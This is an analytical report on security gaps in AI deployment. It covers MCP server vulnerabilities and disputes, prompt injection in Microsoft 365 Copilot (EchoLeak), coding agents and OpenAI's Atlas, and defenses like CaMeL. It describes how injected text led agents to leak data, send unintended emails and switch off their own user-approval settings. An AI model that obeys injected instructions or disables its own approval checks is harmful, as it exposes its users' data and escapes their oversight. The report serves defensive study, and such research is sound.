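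NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024) summarises a study by Raviv Murciano-Goroff, Ran Zhuo and Shane Greenstein of medium and large US organisations that ran their websites on Apache, a free web server program. The researchers used archived copies of the websites to find which version of Apache each organisation ran between 2000 and 2018. In an average month, 68% were running a version with a known severe vulnerability, and 57% were doing so even though a fixed version was available.

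| Organisations | Type of flaw | Share affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI suppliers (Hinton) | Critical, unpatched | 34.2% |
| All organisations monitored (Black Kite) | Critical | 53.77% |
| Medium and large US users of Apache (NBER) | Known severe | 68% |
| 50 most widely shared vendors (Black Kite) | Critical | 84% |
| Organisations in general (Datadog) | Known exploitable | 87% |

Only the three Black Kite rates are roughly comparable, because Datadog and the academic researchers used different methods and definitions of a serious flaw. Black Kite's "critical" label should also be read with care, since for the 50 shared vendors it meant a CVSS score of 8 or more, which is lower than CVSS's own threshold for "critical".

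The lower rate for AI suppliers doesn't show that they are more careful. Nearly half of those with a known headcount have ten or fewer employees, and a company that small usually runs fewer systems in which a scanner could find a flaw. On another measure, Black Kite found employees' stolen logins at 1.7% of AI suppliers with up to ten staff and at 60.0% of those with more than 1,000.

Many AI suppliers are also new. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found that new users of Apache were almost 12% less likely to be running a version with a severe vulnerability, probably because they had just installed a recent one. Organisations that used cloud hosting also did better. A young AI company that rents its servers would therefore tend to look good in a scan even if its staff ignored security, and its advantage would fade as the software aged. A fair comparison would match AI suppliers with other companies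 of the same size and age. Without one, the scan is no evidence that AI companies are unusually bad at fixing known flaws, and only weak evidence that they are better.

The 34.2% figure is also uncertain because Black Kite identified the version of each program and looked up its known flaws without testing whether an attacker could use them. A supplier may have fixed a flaw without changing the version number, or switched off the feature that contains it. Ferhat Dikbiyik, Black Kite's chief research and intelligence officer, told Hinton that each flag is "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole."

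Black Kite checked one flaw, Rapid Reset, more closely. It lets an attacker knock a web server offline, but only if the server has a particular feature switched on. Based on version numbers, 2,902 companies appeared to be exposed. Direct tests confirmed the exposure at 963 and found the feature switched off at 1,059. The remaining 880 sat behind delivery networks that made testing impossible. Fewer than half of the companies that Black Kite could test were therefore exposed. That rate can't be applied to the other flaws, because many of them don't depend on an optional feature. The scan also misses software that can't be reached from the internet.

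The scan measures how suppliers maintain their ordinary software and provides little evidence about the security of agents themselves. The finding most relevant to agents concerns n8n, a workflow automation tool that often stores the credentials connecting AI to other systems. Black Kite found 93 AI companies with an n8n flaw that attackers are known to have exploited. That is only about 0.5% of the total, but an intruder who gets into one such tool may obtain credentials for many other systems.

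A customer's check before deployment rarely covers its suppliers' own suppliers. In March 2026 attackers released a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool, that was available for 40 minutes. Mercor, a company that provides data for training AI, installed it and later reported a breach. Mercor's customers had not chosen LiteLLM, and even a customer that reviewed Mercor's security every month would almost certainly not have been checking during those 40 minutes.

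## The Model Context Protocol, from release to vulnerability reports

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it, according to Tom's Hardware. MCP is easier to study than most commercial agents because its specification and the code of thousands of programs that use it are public. Outsiders can date its history fairly well and check the programs for flaws.

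### How a model reads a file through MCP

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a file of meeting notes. The assistant's application contains the model and an MCP client, which handles communication with tools. When the application started, the client connected to an MCP server, a small program on the user's own computer. The client then requested a list of the server's tools, which gave each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. One tool reads files and needs the file's location, or path.

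The client adds these descriptions to the text the model reads. The model chooses the file-reading tool and writes a request containing the notes' file path. The client passes the request to the server, which opens the file and returns its contents. The model then uses the contents to write the summary.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the specification standardises the format of the request but doesn't enforce limits on what the server does with it. If the user meant to share only one folder, the server's programmer has to write a check that the path lies inside that folder. Without the check, a request can reach any file the server can open, a weakness called path traversal.

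An attacker doesn't need access to the computer to exploit the vulnerability. The meeting notes might contain an injected instruction to fetch a different file, and the model might follow it. The server would then receive a correctly formatted request from a trusted client, with a path the attacker chose.

### Growth and the first serious vulnerabilities

Developers took up MCP quickly, creating 1,021 servers in the peak week, according to *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026). Plate and Compagna (*State of Dependency Management 2025*, 2025) analysed 10,663 code repositories containing MCP servers and found that individuals had built 75% of the servers. By May 2026, Sun and colleagues had scanned 39,884 repositories. The two teams collected their repositories separately, so the difference in size is only a rough guide to growth.

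Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, a fourfold increase since the start of the year. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so the number of users is far smaller, but such fast growth probably reflects much wider use.

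The first version of the specification had no rules for authorisation, which is how a server decides what a client may do. A revision in March 2025 added rules based on OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. Even so, *Hunt Them All*, a study by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro, describes most MCP servers as lacking authentication or authorisation.

Independent security analysis began around the same time. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early work, including a list of threats to MCP by Hou and colleagues and an automated scanner by Radosevich and Halloran. Both appeared in the spring of 2025, four to five months after MCP's release. In April, researchers demonstrated an attack on WhatsApp users in which a malicious tool description misled the model.

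The first serious CVEs followed that summer. AgentLair (2026) lists a June 2025 flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. CVE-2025-6514 followed in July with a score of 9.6. It affected mcp-remote, a program with more than 437,000 downloads that connects users to servers on other machines. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how a malicious server could use its reply about where to log in to run a command of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. The flaw was therefore in code for authorisation, which was meant to make remote connections safer.

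### Kjoelen's 99 CVEs and an old weakness

Arve Kjoelen, former chief information security officer of McAfee, analysed 99 MCP-related CVEs published in 2025. About 60% came from command injection, according to *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, an article by Helmet, which sells MCP security software. Kjoelen also found that the MCP flaws tended to be more severe than flaws in AI software overall or in software without AI.

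Command injection can occur when a program builds an operating system command by joining its own text to text from outside. Some characters have a special meaning in commands, such as marking where one ends and the next begins. If the outside text contains these characters and the program doesn't deal with them, the computer may run part of that text as a command. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this. They can pass the outside text as a separate argument that the system never interprets as a command, or accept only values from a fixed list.

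Command injection is also common outside AI. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')* links 5,909 recorded vulnerabilities to it. Prompt injection also turns data into instructions, but programmers have no equally reliable way to prevent it. A high share of command injection therefore suggests that much of the problem is temporary, because developers could fix these flaws without solving prompt injection.

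Experienced developers have made these old mistakes too. In January 2026, three flaws became public in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Kennedy reports that two involved missing checks on paths, and that in the third the server passed unchecked text to Git's command line. Anthropic had published the server as an example for other developers to copy. In October, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on another old weakness, server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker use a server to reach addresses that should be off limits. According to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the organisations that fixed it included Google, JPMorgan and the French government's digital agency. Money and expertise evidently didn't prevent such errors, though these organisations may have been new to building MCP servers.

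Kjoelen's total of 99 is less certain than the prominence of command injection, because "MCP" also stands for other things and keyword searches return many irrelevant records. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 CVE records and kept 24 as of February 2026. In a separate search, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) began with 116 and kept 35 that directly concerned open-source MCP servers. If Kjoelen's 99 contained a similar share of false matches, only 20 to 30 would be about MCP, though he may have already removed them. Command injection is also among the most common types in the set of 24.

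CVE searches also miss real flaws. The second of these projects also searched security advisories and issue reports on GitHub, and ended up with 53 vulnerabilities. A search of CVE records alone would have missed at least 18 of them.

The total also depends on how hard people look for flaws. Sun and colleagues built a program that first searches a server's code for suspicious paths from a tool's input to a dangerous operation. It then tries to write a request in ordinary language that leads an agent to trigger the flaw. They confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws and had received 67 CVE identifiers by the time they published. One team added two-thirds as many CVEs as Kjoelen counted for all of 2025. That increase came from more searching and isn't evidence that MCP servers became less secure.

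### The dispute over starting local servers

An MCP client can connect to a server over the internet or start one on the same computer. To start a local server, the application gives the SDK a command, the SDK runs it, and the client and server then exchange messages through standard input and output (STDIO). If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after running the command.

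This is harmless if the application's developer wrote the command. But some products let users add MCP servers on a settings page, and whatever they enter there becomes the command. If strangers can reach the page, they can run commands on the machine that runs the product.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in MCP's design. The company had sent developers more than 30 reports, obtained ten CVEs and run commands on six live platforms. It argued that every developer who uses the SDKs inherits the risk, and that Anthropic could protect them all with one change. It suggested that developers could set the permitted commands in advance and let users choose from a list, or that the SDK could refuse to run arbitrary commands until the developer switched on an option clearly marked as unsafe.

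Anthropic declined to change the design. OX Security reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour a secure default and held developers responsible for checking input. However, the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected", according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists Amazon, NVIDIA and LangChain among the developers that also rejected its findings as expected behaviour. Some of those developers replied that their product was meant to let users run code, or that it ran the code in an isolated environment.

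Anthropic has a good technical argument, because a function that exists to start programs can't distinguish a program chosen by the developer from one chosen by an attacker. The main objection to filtering the commands, given by VentureBeat, is that it would either break the start-up mechanism or move the malicious part one layer down. OX's tests support this. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain programs, but OX used the options of a permitted program to run something else. A list of permitted complete commands would be safer, because an attacker couldn't change the options. But it would stop users from adding servers that the developer hadn't foreseen, which is often the purpose of the settings page.

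OX's best argument is that so many developers made the same mistake. Other researchers had separately reported the same problem in at least five more products, including the coding tool Cursor and the chat application LibreChat. An option marked as unsafe wouldn't block an attack by itself, but it would warn programmers when they needed to add a check. Anthropic could have added such an option without accepting that the design was flawed.

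OX's figures for the scale of the problem are weaker. It cites more than 150 million downloads and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances", but an application is at risk only if an outsider can influence the command. OX also has a commercial interest, because its own product now detects this pattern.

Products that rely on the same specification share one CVE only if the specification cannot be used securely. Ten separate CVEs are therefore what one would expect if Anthropic was right. If OX's description of a single design flaw had been accepted, the same problem might have produced one CVE.

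Fixes came product by product. When OX published its findings, it listed three of the ten products with CVEs as patched. The maker of a fourth had added a warning, and the makers of the other six had only been notified. In its later advisory, OX noted that the agent platform LettaAI had patched its hosted service, but OX still listed every version of the downloadable software as affected. In October 2026, IBM disclosed further critical flaws in the agent-building tool Langflow, which Trent (2026) connects to MCP in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*.

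By then Anthropic no longer owned the protocol, having donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. The current specification appeared on 28 July 2026. The announcement on the project's official blog mentions no change to how clients start local servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The security changes mainly concern remote servers. For example, clients must now check which login service sent a response and may not reuse one service's credentials with another.

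The new version may also create risks. Akamai, which sells internet security services, warned that attackers could tamper with information that servers used to keep and clients now hold, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). Attackers could also send a request whose header doesn't match its body, so that a filter reading only the header lets it through. The specification requires servers to reject such mismatches (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but this works only if each server's developer implements the rule. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the revision moves security work from the protocol to developers. OX had objected to much the same division of responsibility in April.

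### Why estimates range from 86% to less than 1%

Of 2,614 MCP servers, 82% "use file system operations prone to Path Traversal", according to Kennedy, who writes for the security company Endor Labs. The figure comes from a report by Plate and Compagna, also published by Endor Labs. The report's summary describes functions that need careful security controls. One of the most repeated claims about MCP changes the figure's meaning by saying that 82% of the servers were vulnerable to path traversal. *MCP CVEs Q1 2026*, for example, presents it this way.

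The server that read the meeting notes opens files, so it would count towards the 82% even if its programmer had written a perfect check on the path. The figure measures how many servers need such a check, but not how many lack one.

Oliveira and Fiser tried to find out how many servers an attacker could exploit. They had an AI agent examine more than 19,000 repositories, and it flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities. A second pass removed obvious errors and left just over 15,000. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent based on a different model, which kept 438. They then reviewed the 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample. Over half of the 438 failed because the agent had ignored the context. It might report that an attacker could change a database, even though the tool already allowed users to do so.

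Oliveira and Fiser estimated from this that between 600 and 1,650 repositories, or 3.1% to 8.6%, contain exploitable vulnerabilities. The top of the range allows for real flaws that the last agent wrongly discarded. Their central estimate of 770 mistakenly applies the 4.1% to 19,000 repositories, when 4.1% is the share of flagged flaws that were real, not the share of repositories with a real flaw. Applying 4.1% to the roughly 15,000 flagged flaws gives about 610 exploitable flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories, so at the same ratio the 610 would be in about 450 repositories, or 2.3%. The true share could be higher if the agents missed many flaws.

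Other researchers used tests that fall between these two, or stricter ones:

| Source | Sample | What counted | Share of sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 repositories | Code analysis found at least one type of weakness | 86% |
| Kennedy | 2,614 servers | The code uses file operations that need a check | 82% |
| Divya | 273 servers | A test confirmed that a tool broke a security rule | 43% |
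| Oliveira and Fiser | Over 19,000 repositories | Reviewers judged a flaw exploitable (extrapolated) | 3.1–8.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | An agent triggered one of three types of flaw | At most 0.27% |

*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) describes ToFu, the program that produced the 43% figure. ToFu sends a tool hostile inputs and checks whether the tool stays within the limits in its own description. A tool fails if, for example, it is supposed to read only one folder but opens a file elsewhere. This comes closest to measuring how often programmers leave out a check they need, but a failed test doesn't mean that an attacker could exploit the server everywhere it is installed.

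Researchers also disagree about what an attacker can control. Oliveira and Fiser generally dismissed flaws in local servers that required direct access to the server, since anyone with that access could already do worse. They acknowledge that some of the flaws they set aside might be exploitable. A prompt injection can let an attacker choose a tool's inputs without direct access. Sun and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, but their share is still the lowest because they looked for only three types of flaw and counted only those that their program could trigger through an agent.

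Figures given as a share of repositories can also be misleading because many repositories may have no users. Oliveira and Fiser themselves wondered whether MCP servers outnumbered the people using them. One flaw in a popular server can matter more than hundreds in abandoned projects. Framelink's server for the design program Figma had more than 600,000 downloads when researchers reported a command injection flaw in it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tests running servers reachable from the internet, whereas two of the earlier studies it reviews, of 1,899 repositories and 67,057 registry entries, examined only code or listings.

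Each row in the table is a single measurement, and the researchers used different samples and tests, so the table can't show whether newer servers are safer than older ones.

### The dates for MCP

| Event | Date | Months after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | November 2024 | 0 |
| Wide adoption | During 2025 | No clear threshold |
| First independent security analyses | Spring 2025 | 4 to 5 |
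| First serious CVE | June 2025 | 7 |
| Fix | Separate for each product | No single date |
| Exploitation of a listed flaw | By 3 April 2026 | 17 |

A delay of four to five months is fairly short for a new standard, but it applies only to the protocol, not to the thousands of servers built on it. The three flaws in Anthropic's Git server became public 14 months after MCP's release, and most servers by individual developers have probably never had a manual review. Automated scanning could help close this gap. Sun and colleagues' program checked almost 40,000 repositories, though only for three types of flaw, and developers still have to fix the flaws that scanning finds.

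The Model Context Protocol project announced in November that it will release a new version of the specification every six months, with the next due on 30 March 2027. The project will keep features available for at least a year after marking them as outdated. This gives developers time to adapt, but an insecure feature could stay in use long after the project has replaced it.

The exploitation date is the least certain. CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a flaw in MCPJam Inspector, another tool for testing servers, as exploited on 3 April 2026. It bases this on one public report, to which it assigns a confidence of 0.70, and notes that the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers had already used MCP to cause harm in September 2025, when a malicious MCP package for the email service Postmark copied messages that users sent through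 it. That attack relied on users trusting the package, not on a programming error of the kind a CVE normally records.

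## Prompt injection in office assistants and coding agents

Unlike command injection, prompt injection has no reliable fix. How long it could keep security work behind deployment depends on how well developers can limit the damage without one.

### Why the model has no boundary to enforce

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on 8 December 2025.

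The recruiter's software joins the instruction and the CV into a single text, called the prompt. The model then predicts what comes next, one small piece of text (a token) at a time. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve them for interview, that line reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's instruction. The model may well ignore the line because training has made that response more likely, but no rule in the software prevents the model from following it.

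Databases once had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. It works like command injection, except that the attacker's text becomes part of a query in SQL, a database language. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the query and the outside text to the database separately. This works for every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Nothing comparable exists inside a language model. Developers can mark outside text as data, train the model to prioritize the user's instructions, and filter out suspicious content. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but warns against relying on filters for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

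SQL injection also shows how long a problem can last after people understand it. According to David C, researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it is now rare. Bringing it under control took well over a decade, even though a complete fix existed.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this information by sending an employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

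The email contained instructions written as if they were meant for the employee. They took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. Copilot then followed the instructions and put sensitive information into its answer, in a form that made the employee's software send it to the attacker. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee had to use Copilot as usual but didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

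The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, which is the text it was working from when it answered. According to Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), this included the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams messages. That is serious, but it didn't give the attacker access to all of a company's files, because Copilot could only read what the employee could, and only the part it had retrieved was exposed.

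Microsoft already had three defenses against this kind of attack: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of the sites that Copilot's web page could load content from. EchoLeak got past all three. The link filter and site list are ordinary software, so a programmer can close a specific hole in either. The classifier is harder to repair because the email looked like normal business correspondence.

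| Event | Date | Months after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General release of Microsoft 365 Copilot | 1 November 2023 | 0 |
| Over 10,000 businesses using it | By mid-2024 | About 8 |
| Aim reports EchoLeak to Microsoft | January 2025 | 14 |
| First attempt at a fix | April 2025 | 17 |
| Full fix | May 2025 | 18 |
| Publication of the flaw and its CVE record | 11 June 2025 | 19 |
| Known exploitation | None | |

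The release date comes from *Microsoft 365 Copilot is generally available* (TJ_Devine, 2023), and the other dates come from Reddy and Gujral. The delay before independent testing was shorter than the 14 months in the table. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said his team had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked, so Aim's testing probably started in the autumn of 2024. Ravia mentions earlier attacks on chatbots that needed more help from the user, so others may have tested Copilot before Aim did.

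Gruss told Fortune that five months to fix the flaw was "on the (very) high side" (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). He was presumably counting up to publication, since the full fix came about four months after the flaw was reported. One reason he gave was that this kind of flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. That part of the delay should shrink with experience.

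GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier for the EchoLeak flaw on 9 April 2025, two months before the record became public. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, the company published the notice only for transparency. If it had not done so, EchoLeak might never have been included in CVE counts.

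Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none. Microsoft ran the service, so it was in the best position to check, but its statement to Goldman didn't explain how it had checked. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, by which they mean that the researchers' demonstration worked on a product in use. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a serious flaw can remain in a popular product for more than a year, but it isn't evidence that anyone suffered losses.

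A similar flaw appeared a year later. In June 2026 Thailand's national computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, described SearchLeak in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). SearchLeak combined prompt injection with ordinary web flaws to take emails and files through Microsoft 365 Copilot's search. The same type of weakness returned in a product from one of the world's richest software companies, as one would expect if the cause is structural. But SearchLeak was somewhat harder to use than EchoLeak, because the victim had to click on a link.

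### The same weakness across coding agents

Coding agents provide stronger evidence of a common cause than a single product does, since one product could simply be badly made. These agents read source code, bug reports and web pages, and can usually edit files and run commands.

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report on AI security nearly every day. *Wrap Up*, on his website Embrace the Red, lists 29 posts. Of these, 27 cover 15 named products, 12 of which are coding agents, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and GitHub. The other two cover research agents in general and a demonstration of an AI virus.

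Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, found recurring patterns in the first half of the series. Every attack began with text from an untrusted source. The agent then leaked private data or ran the attacker's commands. In several products, the agent could also edit its own settings, so an injected instruction could turn off the requirement for user approval.

Ari Marzouk, another researcher, spent about six months testing code editors with built-in AI. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that he had found more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which had CVE identifiers, and that some of his attacks worked on every editor he tested. He attributes the flaws to the makers overlooking the editor itself. Code editors have long had features that act automatically on the contents of project files. This was reasonably safe when a developer wrote those files, but now that an agent can write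 them too, an attacker who misleads the agent can use the same features to steal data or run programs.

The two researchers' totals can't be added together, because CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot, appears in both. CVE counts also don't show how many products were vulnerable. The Hacker News describes one attack by Marzouk that worked on six products, but only three of them (Cursor, Roo Code and JetBrains Junie) got CVEs for it. GitHub Copilot and Kiro didn't, and Anthropic dealt with it in Claude Code by adding a security warning.

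Some developers fixed the flaws quickly, while others were slow or never fixed them, according to *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a paper on the August series. Willison found many flaws that developers still hadn't fixed after 90 or 120 days' notice. He thought developers could fix most of these only by making their tools much less useful. If he is right, more experience and staff wouldn't have been enough to clear this part of the backlog.

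The problem hadn't gone away by the following summer. Adversa AI's *Top AI Coding Agent security resources* (2026) describes a way to bypass approval that researchers had documented in six coding products in July. Another finding that month was that Amazon's Kiro changed its own tool settings after reading hidden text on a web page. Rehberger had reported in August 2025 that injected text could make Kiro run an attacker's code. Adversa sells security testing for AI and had disclosed an earlier version of the approval flaw, so it has some interest in presenting these cases as one continuing problem.

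But many of these attacks depended on two weaknesses, and developers know how to fix one of them, the agent's unnecessary ability to change its own permissions. If the software always asks the user before altering a settings file, an injected instruction to alter it will fail unless the user agrees. Running the agent in an isolated environment without access to passwords also limits what an attacker can gain. Not all such controls are dependable, however, and the filters meant to block dangerous commands in open-source agents have often proved weak.

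The long list of coding-agent flaws somewhat overstates the structural problem, because many of them are careless permissions that developers could have avoided in 2025 and could correct now. But developers had no way to fix the model's tendency to follow injected text.

### The argument from architecture

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more privileges than the attacker and uses them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can normally fix such a program by having it check who is making the request. A language model can't make that check reliably, because it receives the user's request and the attacker's as parts of the same text.

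A patch therefore closes one route but leaves the cause in place. After EchoLeak, Microsoft could remove the type of link that had carried the data out, but Copilot would still read emails from strangers alongside confidential files, and another attacker could look for another way to get data out. Gruss made much the same argument to Goldman, saying that agents process trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'".

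OpenAI largely accepted this two weeks after the NCSC article. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. It also described a successful attack on the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. When a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across a malicious email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

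Unlike the NCSC, which had nothing to sell, Gruss had a commercial reason to call the problem fundamental, because Aim sold protection against it. OpenAI's admission is stronger evidence than his claim because it was about the company's own product, although a company can also find it convenient to describe its failures as unavoidable.

OpenAI responded by searching for attacks faster than outsiders could. It trained a language model to write injections, tested them on a simulated copy of the agent, and showed the attacking model the agent's reasoning so that it could revise the injection and try again. This process found strategies that the company's human testers had missed. OpenAI used the successful attacks to train a new version of the agent's model. All Atlas users already had the new version when OpenAI published the article.

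The company can see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't, and it has more computing power than most of them. It can also update every user's model at once. But the method can only reduce how often attacks succeed. It doesn't guarantee protection against attacks the company hasn't found, and attackers will also have better models to help them search.

The architectural argument convincingly explains why attacks continue, but it doesn't show that the gap must widen or stay dangerous. Companies still use email, although email scams have never had a complete fix either. David C himself recommends limiting what a misled model can do, and not using language models where the remaining risk is too high.

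### Designs that separate the plan from the data

The most direct reply is that the model doesn't need to distinguish instructions from data if the software around it keeps them apart. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts as two models and an interpreter, which runs code and checks each step.

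Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send Julie a summary. A planning model receives the request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program to fetch the notes, have them summarised and send the result to Julie. An interpreter runs the program and passes the notes to a second model, which summarises them but has no access to tools. The interpreter then sends the summary to Julie without passing it to the planning model.

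If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, the model that reads them may well be fooled. But that model can't send anything, and the program has no step for emailing a stranger. As with a parameterised query, the program's instructions are fixed before the untrusted text arrives.

The attacker could still make the summary false. Protection is harder when the user asks the agent to send the summary to whoever the notes name as chair, because the recipient's address then comes from untrusted text. The interpreter tracks where each piece of information came from, and it can block the email if a policy forbids sending private data to an address found in an outside document.

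In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models, running each on 949 tasks that contained an injected instruction. In these tests, one agent divided a job among several others.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
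| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

In each of the few attacks that still succeeded, one agent read an attacker's text and included it in a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as an instruction from its user. In a separate demonstration, the researchers planted text in a database of job applicants. An agent that was supposed to send a summary to a colleague also emailed it to an outside address, even though every agent was using CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues then added a separate channel for untrusted data between agents, and no attack succeeded after that.

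This protection makes agents less useful. On a set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extra channel reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models. If this pattern holds, CaMeL will reduce completion less as models improve, which supports the view that the gap is temporary. However, the researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on where data could go, and strict policies would probably reduce completion further.

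The table also shows why a company might not adopt CaMeL. On this test, GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and gained no measurable benefit, because no attack had succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against judging CaMeL on these figures alone, since the test used a fixed set of attacks and other researchers have broken every leading model they tested with adaptive attacks. CaMeL guarantees that certain attacks can't work, and a test in which those attacks already fail without it can't measure the value of that guarantee.

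CaMeL also works best when the agent can plan before it reads anything. A coding agent often has to run a program, read the error message and decide what to do next, so text it didn't write keeps influencing its choices. *INFUSE* (2026) tested CaMeL and a similar system, Progent, in versions adapted for agents that use a command shell. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent reduced the agents' usefulness by 64 to 75% on three of the four models measured. Training the model to resist injections worked better. Other adaptations may do better, but the result suggests that coding agents, where researchers have found so many flaws, are also among the hardest to protect with such systems.

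David C favours a simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule EchoLeak would have failed, because Copilot could not have opened internal files while reading an outsider's email. But Copilot also could not have answered a question that needed both, such as whether a customer's complaint matches the contract. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, which leaves customers to choose between safety and convenience.

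### How often attacks still succeed

Models have become much harder to mislead, even without a new design. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, compares two of the company's models:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating a computer, single attempt | 17.8% | 0.43% |
| Using a browser, without safeguards | 80.41% | 0.68% |
| Using a browser, with safeguards | 7.43% | 0.00% |

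The fall is too large to be chance, but the lowest figures are less precise than they look. The 0.68% is one success in 148 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%.

Anthropic's later models have kept improving. According to Digital Applied (2026), the company reported that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In its system card for Opus 5 the following month, Anthropic wrote that the model's largest gain in its agent safety tests was in resistance to prompt injection. Progress at OpenAI has been less even. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, where agents are mainly exposed.

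The rate a developer measures may not hold in other settings. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured 1.5% for Fable 5, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's coding test, but their test used different tasks and had several agents working together.

Even a very low success rate can produce many successful attacks. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts could expect about 43 to work at a rate of 0.43%, compared with about 1,780 at Opus 4.6's rate of 17.8%. Sending 10,000 emails costs almost nothing, so 43 successes may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which victims respond.

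For an attacker with one particular target, what matters is the chance of succeeding at least once. At Mythos Preview's rate of 0.43% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would give a 58% chance. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 show that real attempts aren't independent. At a rate of 17.8%, eight independent attempts would have given attackers a 79% chance, but according to SuperAlign they needed 200 to reach 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Evidently, attacks worked quickly on some tasks and almost never on others. The 58% for Mythos Preview is therefore probably too high, unless an attacker can learn a lot from each failure.

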